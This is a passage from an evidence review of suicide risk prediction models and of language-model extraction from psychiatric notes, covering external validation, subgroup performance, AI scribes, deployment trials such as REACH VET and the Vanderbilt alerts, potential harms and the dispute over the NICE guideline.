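In the cohort studies, more than half of the patients who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had scored below the models' cut-off. The researchers conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than older risk scales. They rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

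The case-control studies report much higher sensitivity than the cohort studies. One reason is that some of the case-control studies did not test prediction. Controls who are easy to tell apart from cases could also explain part of the higher AUC. The larger share of cases in the case-control samples cannot explain the higher sensitivity on its own, because sensitivity does not depend on how common the outcome is.

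"Fernandes 2018" is the South London study described earlier, and its figures are for the tool that detected recorded suicide attempts. "Edgcomb 2023" is the study that checked how well codes and other data identified children's suicide-related emergency visits. Both are among the 13 estimates used for the case-control row. Removing them could change that row, but not the cohort results, which are the main support for the conclusion.

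The model by Bentley and colleagues ranked patients by suicide risk better than clinicians' overall ratings did in every setting. But according to the meta-analysis, only 2.2% of the patients the model flagged had a suicide attempt within 180 days.

### When a weak prediction can justify a cheap intervention

A positive predictive value of 5% might justify phoning a patient, though it would be a poor reason to detain them in hospital. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model with a specificity of 95% selected patients for interventions. Active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the model's sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it was at least 36%. The pooled sensitivities in cohort studies, 45% to 46%, are above both thresholds.

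Spittal and colleagues object that a high cut-off gives the intervention to few people, and that many people below it could also have benefited. To compare the choices in the worked example, suppose a follow-up call prevented one in five suicides, an invented figure, and worked equally well for everyone.

| Who gets a call | Calls | Suicides prevented | Calls per suicide prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
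| Flagged patients | 523 | 5 | 105 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Calling everyone prevents twice as many deaths as calling only the patients the model selects, but it takes 19 times as many calls. A hospital that can make all 10,000 calls doesn't need the model. If it can make only 523, using the model to choose patients would prevent about five deaths a year, while choosing them at random would prevent about one every two years.

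The better choice therefore depends on the group of patients as well as the model. Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm should have their needs assessed, be treated for risk factors that can change, and receive effective aftercare. This is realistic for a fairly small group in which about one in six harm themselves again within a year. It would be much harder to offer the same care to everyone leaving a general hospital.

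McCoy and colleagues examined that wider group with a decision curve, which weighs the benefit of correct flags against the harm of false ones. Their model was most useful for interventions worth offering once predicted risk reaches a threshold between about 0.25% and 1%. Acting at 0.25% means treating about 400 people to reach one who would otherwise have the event, which is plausible for a phone call or a leaflet but not for a hospital admission. Dimambro and colleagues likewise propose automated check-ins, peer support and help with sleep or exercise for veterans at lower risk.

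Xiao, Walsh and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the models than Spittal and colleagues. In *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not*, they argue that health systems lack the shared infrastructure to evaluate, select and maintain the models. The figures are compatible with their optimism when the intervention is cheap and harmless. The figures give much less support to using a model to decide who can safely go without care, because half of the deaths in the worked example were among patients the model did not flag.

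## Testing at other hospitals, in patient subgroups and over time

A system that does well on held-out patients from the hospital that built it may not do as well elsewhere or in later years. The training and test notes were written by the same clinicians, using the same forms, codes and phrases. Five further tests can show how much the result depends on these similarities.

| Test | What it can reveal | What to do if the system fails |
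|---|---|---|
| Later period, same hospital | Changes in codes, forms or treatment | Recalibrate if it still ranks patients well, otherwise retrain on recent records |
| Another hospital | Reliance on local wording, coding or patients | Retrain on local records, or withdraw it if there are too few cases |
| Each care setting | A good average that hides poor results on, say, psychiatric wards | Build a separate model for that setting, or don't use the system there |
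| Each patient group | More missed cases or false alarms in some groups | Retrain with more data from the group, and withdraw the system if the gap remains |
| Silent running on live records, with scores hidden from staff | Data that arrive late or not at all, and the real number of flags | Fix the data supply and repeat the test |

Recalibrating is the cheapest repair. It corrects the predicted probabilities, usually with a formula such as

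corrected log odds = a + b × original log odds

where a and b come from recent local outcomes. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't help a model that ranks them badly. Retraining can, but it needs many more cases.

### Later years at the same hospitals

In *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data*, Walker, Shortreed and colleagues (2021) tested models that the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems, had built on visits from 2009 to 2015. They applied the models to visits from 2014 to 2017 at the same seven systems. Meanwhile, American hospitals switched to a new revision of the diagnostic code list. Recorded diagnoses also changed, with the share of mental health visits by patients with a recent personality disorder diagnosis rising from 6% to 16%.

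| Outcome within 90 days | Type of visit | Original AUC | Later AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | Mental health specialist | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Suicide attempt | General medical | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Suicide | Mental health specialist | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Suicide | General medical | 0.833 | 0.804 |

The models for suicide attempts ranked patients as well as before. The models for suicide deaths did somewhat worse, although the confidence intervals for general medical visits overlap.

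Walker and colleagues call the models well calibrated, which is true for most visits but less so for those with the highest scores, where staff would be most likely to act. Among the top 0.5% of mental health visits, the predicted risk of a suicide attempt was 17.4% and the observed risk was 12.0%. Because the attempt models still ranked visits well by risk, recalibrating them would probably be enough to correct this.

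### Moving a model to another hospital

The same network's models for predicting suicide attempts did much worse in Massachusetts. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied the published weights to 755,322 outpatient visits at UMass Memorial Health, 1,141 of which were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. They also trained new models on local data, including traditional models such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and deep learning models such as TabNet. All the models used structured data, not notes.

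| Model tested at UMass | AUC, primary care | AUC, mental health specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Same type of model, retrained locally (best version) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| TabNet (best version) | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The published weights had an AUC of about 0.85 where the network developed them, so the drop was 0.18 to 0.20. Part of the drop may come from differences in the records. The original health systems are also insurers, so their data include claims for care elsewhere. Attempts followed 0.44% of visits in the network's data but 0.15% at UMass. If UMass's records missed attempts treated at other hospitals, some correct predictions would have counted as errors.

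The gain from local training is probably overestimated. Josselyn and colleagues split their data by visit, not by patient. Someone who attends weekly has about a dozen visits in the 90 days before an attempt, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. A model can then match those visits by the patient's combination of age, diagnoses and drugs, which could explain part of the AUC of 0.98. When XGBoost was trained on primary care visits instead, its AUC on mental health visits was 0.81.

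XGBoost trained on mental health visits ranked primary care visits by suicide risk almost as well as the version trained on primary care (0.79 against 0.80). But at the standard cut-off of 0.5, it identified none of the later suicide attempts. Changing the cut-off or recalibrating the model should come before retraining.

Josselyn and colleagues conclude that traditional models were better on most measures but that deep learning was more sensitive. The difference in sensitivity mostly reflects how many visits each model flagged. In primary care, one version of TabNet, a deep learning model, found about 66 of the 151 test visits that preceded a suicide attempt, with around 6,700 false alarms. XGBoost, a traditional model, found 33, with about 37 false alarms.

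In a study of US Navy clinics, local retraining also looked better than it was. Ripperger, Kolli and colleagues (2023), in *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model*, applied the Vanderbilt model unchanged at the Navy's branch clinics, where it reached an AUC of 0.77. Retraining raised the AUC to 0.92, even though the researchers kept each patient's visits together when splitting the data into training and test sets. But when they trained a model on two years of visits and tested it on the next three, the AUC was only about 0.74, close to that of the imported model. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop. Josselyn and colleagues did not test on later years at UMass.

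Hospitals can also share a method and each estimate their own model weights. In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, five health systems did this using the same code, and the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. Some weights differed greatly. For example, a diagnostic code for severe recurrent depression with psychosis was a much stronger predictor at the children's hospital than elsewhere. The study is good evidence that the method works in different places, but it doesn't show that one hospital could use another's finished model.

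### Symptom extraction at a second hospital

Clinicians at another hospital may word things differently, which is an additional problem for systems that read notes. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 309 documents from a second Colombian psychiatric hospital, using the same annotation team. Macro-F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16 on the 97 concepts with enough mentions at both hospitals.

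| Fine-tuned model | Macro-F1, first hospital | Macro-F1, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Aya-35B | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-small | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-small trained on invented notes | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Larger models generally lost less performance. Most of the loss was in recall. Qwen2.5-7B's recall fell from 0.76 to 0.58, while its precision fell from 0.89 to 0.82. With those averages, the model would report a symptom about a sixth less often at the second hospital even if the notes mentioned it equally often. A researcher could mistake this for a real difference between the patients.

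The two sets of documents also came from partly different sections of the record, so unfamiliar wording may not be the only cause. Both hospitals are psychiatric and in the same country, so a general hospital or a hospital in Spain would be a harder test.

### Silent running and psychiatric wards

In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran the Vanderbilt model for 296 days without sending alerts to staff, so its scores could not affect anyone's treatment. The model made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients.

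The model had an AUC of 0.90 in development. On live records, its accuracy depended on the setting and the outcome.

| Setting | AUC, suicidal ideation within 30 days | AUC, suicide attempt within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical centre | 0.836 | 0.797 |
| Adult hospital | 0.770 | 0.842 |
| Emergency department | 0.777 | 0.700 |
| Psychiatric inpatients | 0.634 | 0.544 |

The figures usually quoted, 0.836 and 0.634, are for suicidal ideation, although Walsh and colleagues don't specify the outcome in their abstract. For suicide attempts among psychiatric inpatients, the model did little better than guessing.

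Ranking patients by suicide risk is harder on a psychiatric ward because they have more risk factors in common. Suppose a model gives one point for any psychiatric diagnosis, and that in a general hospital 80% of patients who later attempt suicide have a diagnosis, compared with 20% of the rest. The model's AUC there is 0.80. On a psychiatric ward, every patient has a diagnosis, so the AUC is 0.50. The Vanderbilt model used more information, but diagnoses, psychiatric drugs and earlier admissions are all common on such a ward.

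This also explains how the AUC for ideation could be higher across the whole centre than in any single setting. Part of the model's apparent skill came from distinguishing psychiatric patients from surgical ones, which psychiatrists can do without help. Walsh and colleagues add that treatment on psychiatric wards may prevent some predicted events and that there were few patients there. The study recorded only 129 attempts. Its published confidence intervals are extremely narrow because the researchers produced them by varying the minimum length of patients' records. Ordinary sampling error for the AUC of 0.797 would be about 0.05 either way.

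The model was also poorly calibrated in the silent run. About 20% of the patients in the development data had attempted suicide, whereas attempts followed only 0.11% of the live predictions. Correcting for that difference alone would lower a predicted risk of 50% to about 0.4%. Walsh and colleagues recalibrated the model on the first five months of the run, and its predicted risks then matched outcomes in the next five months much better.

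### Patient groups

An average can also hide poor results for some groups of patients. In 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues tested two models that predict suicide within 90 days on nearly 14 million mental health visits. An article from their own institute, Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), reports that the 5% of visits one model rated as highest risk accounted for nearly half of later suicides among White patients but only about 7% among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

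One of the models had an AUC of 0.83 for White patients and 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The second figure is very uncertain (0.51 to 0.69) because only 21 visits by these patients preceded a suicide. The AUC was also low, at 0.64, for patients with no recorded race. Small numbers are unlikely to explain that result, because 313 of these patients' visits preceded a suicide.

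The researchers suggest that some groups have less access to mental health care and fewer recorded diagnoses, so the models have less data about them. Officials may also wrongly record some suicides as accidents, and retraining on the same death records would not fix that. For systems that read notes, differences in how clinicians describe patients could widen the gap in performance between groups. However, Kaiser Permanente audited the suicide attempt model it uses in Washington State and found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance.

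Many hospitals have too few cases for such an audit. The UMass test data for primary care contained only one Black patient who attempted suicide, so the measured sensitivity for Black patients could only be 0% or 100%. With 12 cases, as in the mental health data, a sensitivity of 50% would have a confidence interval of about 25% to 75%. Hospitals may need to pool results from several years or sites.

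Comparisons between patient groups also depend on the measure used. In the Vanderbilt test, the highest-risk group contained one attempt per 176 Black patients and one per 373 White patients. High-risk flags were therefore correct more often for Black patients, but these figures don't show how many attempts the model missed in either group.

### Templates and copied text

A system's precision can fall when a hospital changes how notes are written, even if the patients stay the same. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 notes report current suicidal ideation and another 100 contain a denial. A system correctly flags 45 of the 50 but also flags 5% of the denials, or five notes, so its precision is 90%. The hospital then introduces a template that adds "denies suicidal ideation" to every note unless the clinician changes it. Now 950 notes contain a denial, the system wrongly flags about 48 of them, and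 its precision falls to 48%.

Copied text causes a similar problem. If a new record system makes copying easier, one old overdose may appear in 20 notes instead of three, and a model that counts mentions will give the patient a higher score. Changes outside the notes can also affect what clinicians write in them. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* cites earlier work in which clinicians documented fewer depressive symptoms after patients began completing a depression questionnaire.

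Frydman-Gani and colleagues recommend periodic re-evaluation for this reason. A sudden change in how often a system reports a symptom is a warning sign, especially if it coincides with a new form. Staff can then label a sample of notes from before and after the change.

### Notes that software drafts

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to check and sign. An extraction system may therefore be reading text that another language model wrote.

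AI scribes leave things out more often than they invent them. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 generated sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. At that hallucination rate, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain a hallucination if errors were independent. Omissions are also harder for the clinician to notice, because nothing in the note looks wrong.

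*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), whose lead author works at the company Composo, tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. The paper also found that language models used as checkers detected omissions at close to chance level, so a hospital can't just rely on a second model to find them.

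The equivalent error in psychiatry would be an invented mental state examination. A scribe that works only from audio has no direct evidence of flat affect, poor eye contact or restlessness, so it may leave them out or fill in a normal finding. Transcription errors can also add false symptoms to the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe in a Dutch cardiology clinic turned the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". A symptom extractor could reasonably record that as loss of pleasure.

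Scribes may also make notes more complete. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes and rated the scribe's higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). More thorough notes would increase the number of recorded symptoms even if patients were no sicker. But *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* suggests that concise drafts can lose the psychosocial context and narrative detail that psychologists value.

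Most of this evidence comes from outside psychiatry, so the net effect on psychiatric notes is uncertain. Hospitals can prepare by tracking which notes a scribe drafted and scoring the extraction system on those notes separately. They also need to compare some drafts with recordings, because an annotator who reads only the finished note will not see what is missing.

### When the model itself changes

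A hospital that uses a language model through a company's online service may not control which version it uses. The company can update the model without renaming it, change its safety filters or retire a version. Prompts, software and model versions can all affect psychiatric ratings, so an old validation result may not apply to the new version.

It is safest for a hospital to stay on one dated version of the model, save the prompt and settings, and treat any replacement as a new system. To catch unannounced changes, the hospital can rerun the same stored notes every week. A small set is enough, since 100 notes will show at least one change more than 99% of the time if an update changes 5% of answers. Some hosted models give slightly different answers on identical runs, so staff should measure that variation first. They also need reference labels to judge whether the new answers are better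 or worse.

### Reporting guidelines

Three guidelines help readers check studies like these. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what authors should report about a prediction model, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts the list to large language models. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging whether a study's design or analysis could have biased its results. The table applies some of the main questions from TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI to the UMass study.

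| Question | Josselyn and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Who were the patients, and when and where did they receive care? | Patients aged 13 or over with a mental health diagnosis, at one health system, 2017 to 2025 |
| How did the researchers define the outcome? | Diagnostic codes for self-harm within 90 days |
| Were there enough events? | 1,141 visits before an attempt, but very few in some groups |
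| Did they keep training and test patients apart? | No, they split the data by visit |
| How did they handle rare outcomes? | They gave attempts more weight in training, which can inflate predicted risks |
| Did they report calibration? | It is not among their four performance measures |
| Did they report results for patient groups? | Yes, by race, ethnicity and sex |
| Can others rerun the analysis? | The code and trained models are public, but the data are not |

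The study's detailed reporting, which includes how it split the data, lets readers spot the problem but does not make the AUC of 0.98 trustworthy.

Studies that follow TRIPOD-LLM should also report the exact model version, prompts, settings and details of the annotation. Frydman-Gani and colleagues give the full name of each model, the version of the software that ran it and the setting that limits randomness. They ran downloaded copies of open models, so another hospital can test the same base models on its own notes years later. A hospital can do this with a hosted model only while the company that hosts it still offers that version.

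## Putting such a tool into psychiatric care

A hospital could use the same software to count overdoses for a research project or to help decide whether to discharge a patient. A wrong answer does far more damage in the second case, so the hospital needs far better evidence before using the software that way.

| Use | What an error costs | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cases for research | A biased estimate, with no direct effect on a patient | Accuracy on a labelled sample of local notes |
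| Auditing records | A few minutes of a reviewer's time, or a mistake that stays in the record | The same, plus a check of some unflagged records |
| Tracking outcomes | A patient or clinic seems to improve when it hasn't | Agreement with repeated interviews or questionnaires about change over time |
| Prompting a clinician to ask about suicide | An unnecessary conversation, or a patient whom nobody asks | Local validation and a silent run, then a trial against usual care |
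| Deciding on admission or discharge | A needless detention, or a death after discharge | Randomised trials in which patients do at least as well, including those rated low-risk |

Good results for one use don't justify the uses below it in the table. Research is the most established use. Stewart and Velupillai (2020), in *Applied natural language processing in mental health big data*, report that the de-identified South London records, which cover more than 500,000 patients, had supported over 200 published papers. Researchers can correct a total for known error rates, but a clinician can't correct one patient's result this way. A hospital that starts showing the same output beside patients' names therefore needs new evidence for this riskier use.

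A system that rates single notes well may still miss a patient's recovery if the new note repeats old text. A fair test of outcome tracking therefore needs several notes and several interviews for each patient. If managers use the scores to compare clinics, staff also have a reason to write more optimistic notes.

### How much work the flags create

Suppose a psychiatric service has 2,000 visits a month, and 1% of them are followed by a suicide attempt. A model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% flags 10 of the 20 visits that precede an attempt. It also flags 5% of the other 1,980, which adds 99 false alarms. Staff have 109 flags to follow up, of which 10 are correct, and the model misses the other 10 visits that precede an attempt.

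If each flag takes 30 minutes, staff spend about 55 hours a month on them, roughly a third of a full-time job. A lower cut-off would find more of the patients, but staff hours would grow much faster than the number of patients found.

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% and 95% | 75% and 80% |
| Correct flags | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms | 99 | 396 |
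| Patients missed | 10 | 5 |
| Staff hours | 55 | 206 |

The first ten correct flags take about 5.5 hours each, and the next five take about 30 hours each. The half-hour covers a conversation and a note, but not any treatment that follows. Before turning on the alerts, a service has to decide who will answer them, including at night and for patients who have already gone home. It can then choose a cut-off that produces no more alerts than those staff can handle.

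### What happened when clinicians received the scores

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* describes a trial of Vanderbilt University Medical Center's suicide risk model in its neurology clinics, which did not screen every patient for suicide risk. The trial ran from August 2022 to February 2023. The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) because it estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more. The researchers randomly assigned each flagged visit to either a pop-up alert that interrupted the clinician or a line in the record's side panel reading "elevated suicide risk score".

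Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk at 121 of the 289 visits with a pop-up (42%) and 12 of the 307 with only the side panel (4%). The rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up. The paper describes it as 18-fold higher, but 18 is the odds ratio. Clinicians who chose to assess a patient didn't always record an assessment. The notes documented one at 22% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of those without. In the worked example, clinicians who responded to pop-ups at these rates would choose to assess about four of the ten correctly flagged patients and document an assessment for two.

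A year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians had documented an assessment at 8% of similar visits, twice the rate in the side-panel group. Clinicians in the trial may have come to rely on the pop-up and taken its absence as a sign that they didn't need to ask. The rates may also differ because the assessments were counted differently. The earlier figure came from a search of all the notes, whereas all 74 documented assessments in the trial followed a clinician's choice to assess through the alert, so the trial figures may leave out assessments that clinicians made without using it.

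The trial showed a change in clinicians' behavior but not in patients' outcomes. The researchers found no suicide attempts, recorded suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group in the 30 days after the visits. The trial was too small to detect an effect on attempts, and it had no group receiving usual care. The model's average risk estimate was 3.3% to 3.4%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The records may have missed some attempts, but probably not 19, so the model seems to have overestimated risk in these clinics.

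REACH VET is a Veterans Affairs programme for the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted suicide risk. Each month, coordinators alert these patients' clinicians, who review the treatment and contact the patient. By December 2018, staff were trying to contact 86% of the patients identified and reaching 61%.

A simple before-and-after comparison would make such a programme look better than it is. Patients often enter the top group just after a suicide attempt, so attempts would become less common over the following months even if nobody called the patients. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, therefore made three comparisons at once in 173,313 patients: the six months before they entered the group against the six months after, the top 0.1% against the next 0.2%, and the years with the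 programme against the years without it.

| Change in share of patients with a documented attempt | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme existed (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Most of the fall of ten percentage points would probably have happened without the programme. The programme might explain the remaining two points, which is about 800 fewer patients with a documented attempt among the 40,816 it identified. Adjusting for age and sex more than doubled this estimate, to five points. Such a large change from adjusting for two characteristics is odd, so the smaller figure seems safer. Even the smaller figure depends on the groups being comparable, and some of their trends already differed slightly before patients entered the programme.

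Among patients in the top group who had no recent safety plan (a written plan for coping with a suicidal crisis), 16.8% received one during the programme, compared with 12.8% before it existed. This share barely changed in the comparison group. The programme was also associated with about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients over six months.

McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, looked again with more patients and up to two years of follow-up. A hazard ratio of 1 means no effect, and the ratio for suicide was 1.25 at 12 months (95% interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 months (0.68 to 1.24). The two-year result is compatible with anything from a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over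 a year would take about 1.4 million patients, so even the largest American health system may never detect a small benefit.

Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, asked clinicians in Birmingham what they thought of a model's predictions. The model estimated each patient's risk of a crisis, such as an emergency assessment or admission, within 28 days. Every two weeks for almost six months, four community teams received a list of the 25 patients with the highest estimated risk. The 60 clinicians, most of them nurses, had 1,011 cases to review.

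Clinicians found the predictions useful in about 60% of cases, ticking "not useful" on 340 of the 856 completed forms. Garriga and colleagues report 64%, but that is the share of ticks that were for a benefit (602 of 942), and clinicians could tick several benefits for one patient. One team found 71% of its predictions useless, and the researchers could not explain why.

The lists led clinicians to plan a new contact in 12% of cases. In 81%, they were already managing the risk or had been in touch within the past week. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the lists prevented any crises. *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry* has a similar limitation. It describes a psychosis risk calculator that screened 3,722 South London patients and detected 115. The main result was that 74% of the clinicians contacted responded to the calculator's alerts, or 85% when the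 team also used outreach.

These four models use diagnoses, visits, medications and other structured data, but not clinical notes. Veterans Affairs has started to add notes. *Deploying a national clinical text processing infrastructure* (McManus, Stringer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built a system that extracts mentions of loneliness, sexual trauma and access to lethal means for trial dashboards. They planned to feed these into REACH VET. The department also lists a tool that looks for signs of suicidal ideation in the notes of veterans in specialist care for post-traumatic stress, according to Government Executive (2025). McManus and colleagues give no results for patients, so REACH VET's record is only indirect evidence for tools that read notes.

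A trial under way could show an effect on patients. In *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation*, Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) plan to introduce a risk model, also built on structured data, in random order at clinics in three American health systems and measure suicide attempts.

### What clinicians and young patients think

In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 clinicians who treat young people at two linked institutions in Baltimore. They also interviewed eight clinicians, nine patients and one caregiver. They asked everyone about a hypothetical tool that would calculate suicide risk from the health record.

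In the survey, 40% of the clinicians thought such tools were needed, and 49% saw ethical concerns as a barrier. All eight clinicians interviewed were positive about the tool, provided the hospital introduced it well. They wanted training and clear next steps, especially for staff outside mental health. Some worried that they wouldn't know what to do if a flagged patient missed an appointment or refused help.

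Some young patients thought a flag could help people who are too afraid to raise the subject. They described rushed appointments and the difficulty of confiding in a doctor they had never met. But they wanted doctors to respect a decision not to talk. One said that if a patient came in with a twisted ankle and the doctor spent the visit asking about depression, the doctor would seem not to be listening.

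The two groups disagreed about timing. Most clinicians (62%) wanted warnings of imminent danger before a visit, while young patients doubted that software could provide them, because the record doesn't contain what is happening in a person's life that week. The earlier Vanderbilt comparison lends some support to the patients' doubt, since the model that used records did worse than direct questions over the first week.

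The interviews are a useful source of concerns to investigate but a poor guide to how common those concerns are. The patients' average age was almost 23, so they were mostly adults. The researchers also excluded adolescents recruited from an earlier study who had reported suicidality during that study, which left out some of the people such a tool is meant to find.

### How the tools could harm patients

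The most direct danger is that staff will be falsely reassured when a patient has no flag and offer less care. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that the model missed 98.1% of suicides. It missed so many largely because it flagged so few patients.

Clinicians may also defer to a score when they should question it. McManus and colleagues saw something similar when software highlighted possible mentions of social problems for the people labelling their training notes. The annotators went through the notes too quickly, and the quality of their labels fell. In Birmingham, by contrast, teams rated 38% of the listed patients as low-risk, so they did not simply adopt the model's view. The study's published disagreement rate of 7% is too low a measure of this, because "Do not agree" was one of five possible answers to a question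 about what action they would take, and a clinician who disagreed could instead answer that the team was already managing the risk.

Clinicians in the Baltimore study raised the possibility that a false alarm could frighten a clinician into detaining a patient who was in no danger. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that some people avoid crisis helplines because they fear involuntary hospital treatment, and that emergency interventions can be especially dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Its evidence comes from consultations about helplines and chatbots, not from hospitals. Psychiatric admissions fell with REACH VET, which is somewhat reassuring, but the evaluation did not count involuntary admissions separately.

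Fear of detention could also make the notes less accurate. Some patients already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear an overreaction, and more may do so if they learn that software scores everything the doctor writes. Neither the Vanderbilt trial nor the REACH VET evaluation measured whether patients disclosed less. Veterans in REACH VET missed slightly fewer appointments, so they do not seem to have avoided care altogether.

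When nine out of ten alerts are false, clinicians may stop reading them. One paediatrician in Baltimore preferred some false alarms to missed patients, but warned that people would ignore a tool that raised too many false alarms. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* that alerts that don't interrupt clinicians may tire them less, but the Vanderbilt trial shows how easily clinicians overlook such alerts. That trial could not test whether clinicians tire of pop-ups, because 71 clinicians saw only 289 in six months, about four each.

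Extraction errors can spread through a record in the same way as clinicians' errors. Suppose software reads "mother took an overdose" and adds "overdose" to the patient's list of past problems. A doctor copies the list into a discharge summary, another hospital's software reads the summary, and the patient is now wrongly documented in two places as having attempted suicide. To limit this, software can mark its entries as machine-generated and link each one to the original sentence. McManus and colleagues similarly had a tool for finding lung nodules in scan reports highlight the relevant text so that staff could check it.

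Privacy is harder to protect in notes than in structured data, because names and family details can appear anywhere in the text. Veterans Affairs produces 1.5 to 2 million notes a day and masks identifying details by searching for patterns. Even a failure rate of one note in 10,000 would leave identifying details in 150 to 200 notes a day. Young patients in Baltimore also asked whether companies could buy their data.

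A hospital can reduce the privacy risk by running the software on its own machines. *Integrating Natural Language Processing in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* (Chen, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) describes a research project that uses local language models inside an Oxford trust's secure environment. *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator* reports that another English trust has a contract with a company, Akrivia Health, to process its records. If identifiable notes go to an outside company, US health privacy law generally requires a contract that limits what the company may do with them. EU data protection law treats health information as a special category and requires a specific legal ground for using it.

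Responsibility is often unclear when something goes wrong. A flag leaves a record that the hospital was warned, even if it was one of 109 flags that month and nobody could reach the patient. A clinician in the Baltimore study worried about becoming responsible for people who weren't in the room. Clinicians could face difficult questions in court whether they follow a wrong score or override a correct one. Hospitals can at least decide in writing who has to respond to a flag and how quickly.

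### The dispute over risk scores

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that staff should instead focus on the person's needs and safety. NICE also rejects sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes, whether a computer or a clinician does it. In 2025, NHS England extended this advice to all mental health practitioners.

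Supporters of the guideline cite the tools' poor accuracy but sometimes oversimplify it. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) states that suicide risk tools have a positive predictive value below 5%, "which means they are wrong over 95% of the time". It means that more than 95% of their positive results are wrong, not of all results. A better argument for NICE's position is that a low score can become a reason to refuse care, even though many of the patients who later die by suicide had low scores.

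Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE had too little evidence for such definite advice. Its review included only two studies, both comparing predictions by different kinds of clinician. Neither tested whether using a tool changed patients' outcomes. NICE also left out a large body of research on how well prediction models work. The committee acknowledged relying mainly on its own expertise. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that denial of care is a real concern, but point out that clinicians without a tool may deny care too and that nobody has compared the two. The article discloses that Fazel helped develop several of the tools in question.

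American health systems have taken the opposite approach. In 2018, the Department of Veterans Affairs launched a suicide screening and evaluation program alongside REACH VET, its model for predicting suicide risk. *Proceedings of the Fifth Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research* calls the program the largest population-based strategy of its kind in any US health system. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the department's updated model includes military sexual trauma and partner violence as risk factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The department's 2024 guideline, written with the Department of Defense, is more cautious than its practice. It supports screening with validated questionnaires but says the effect of prediction models on suicide and self-harm still needs evaluation.

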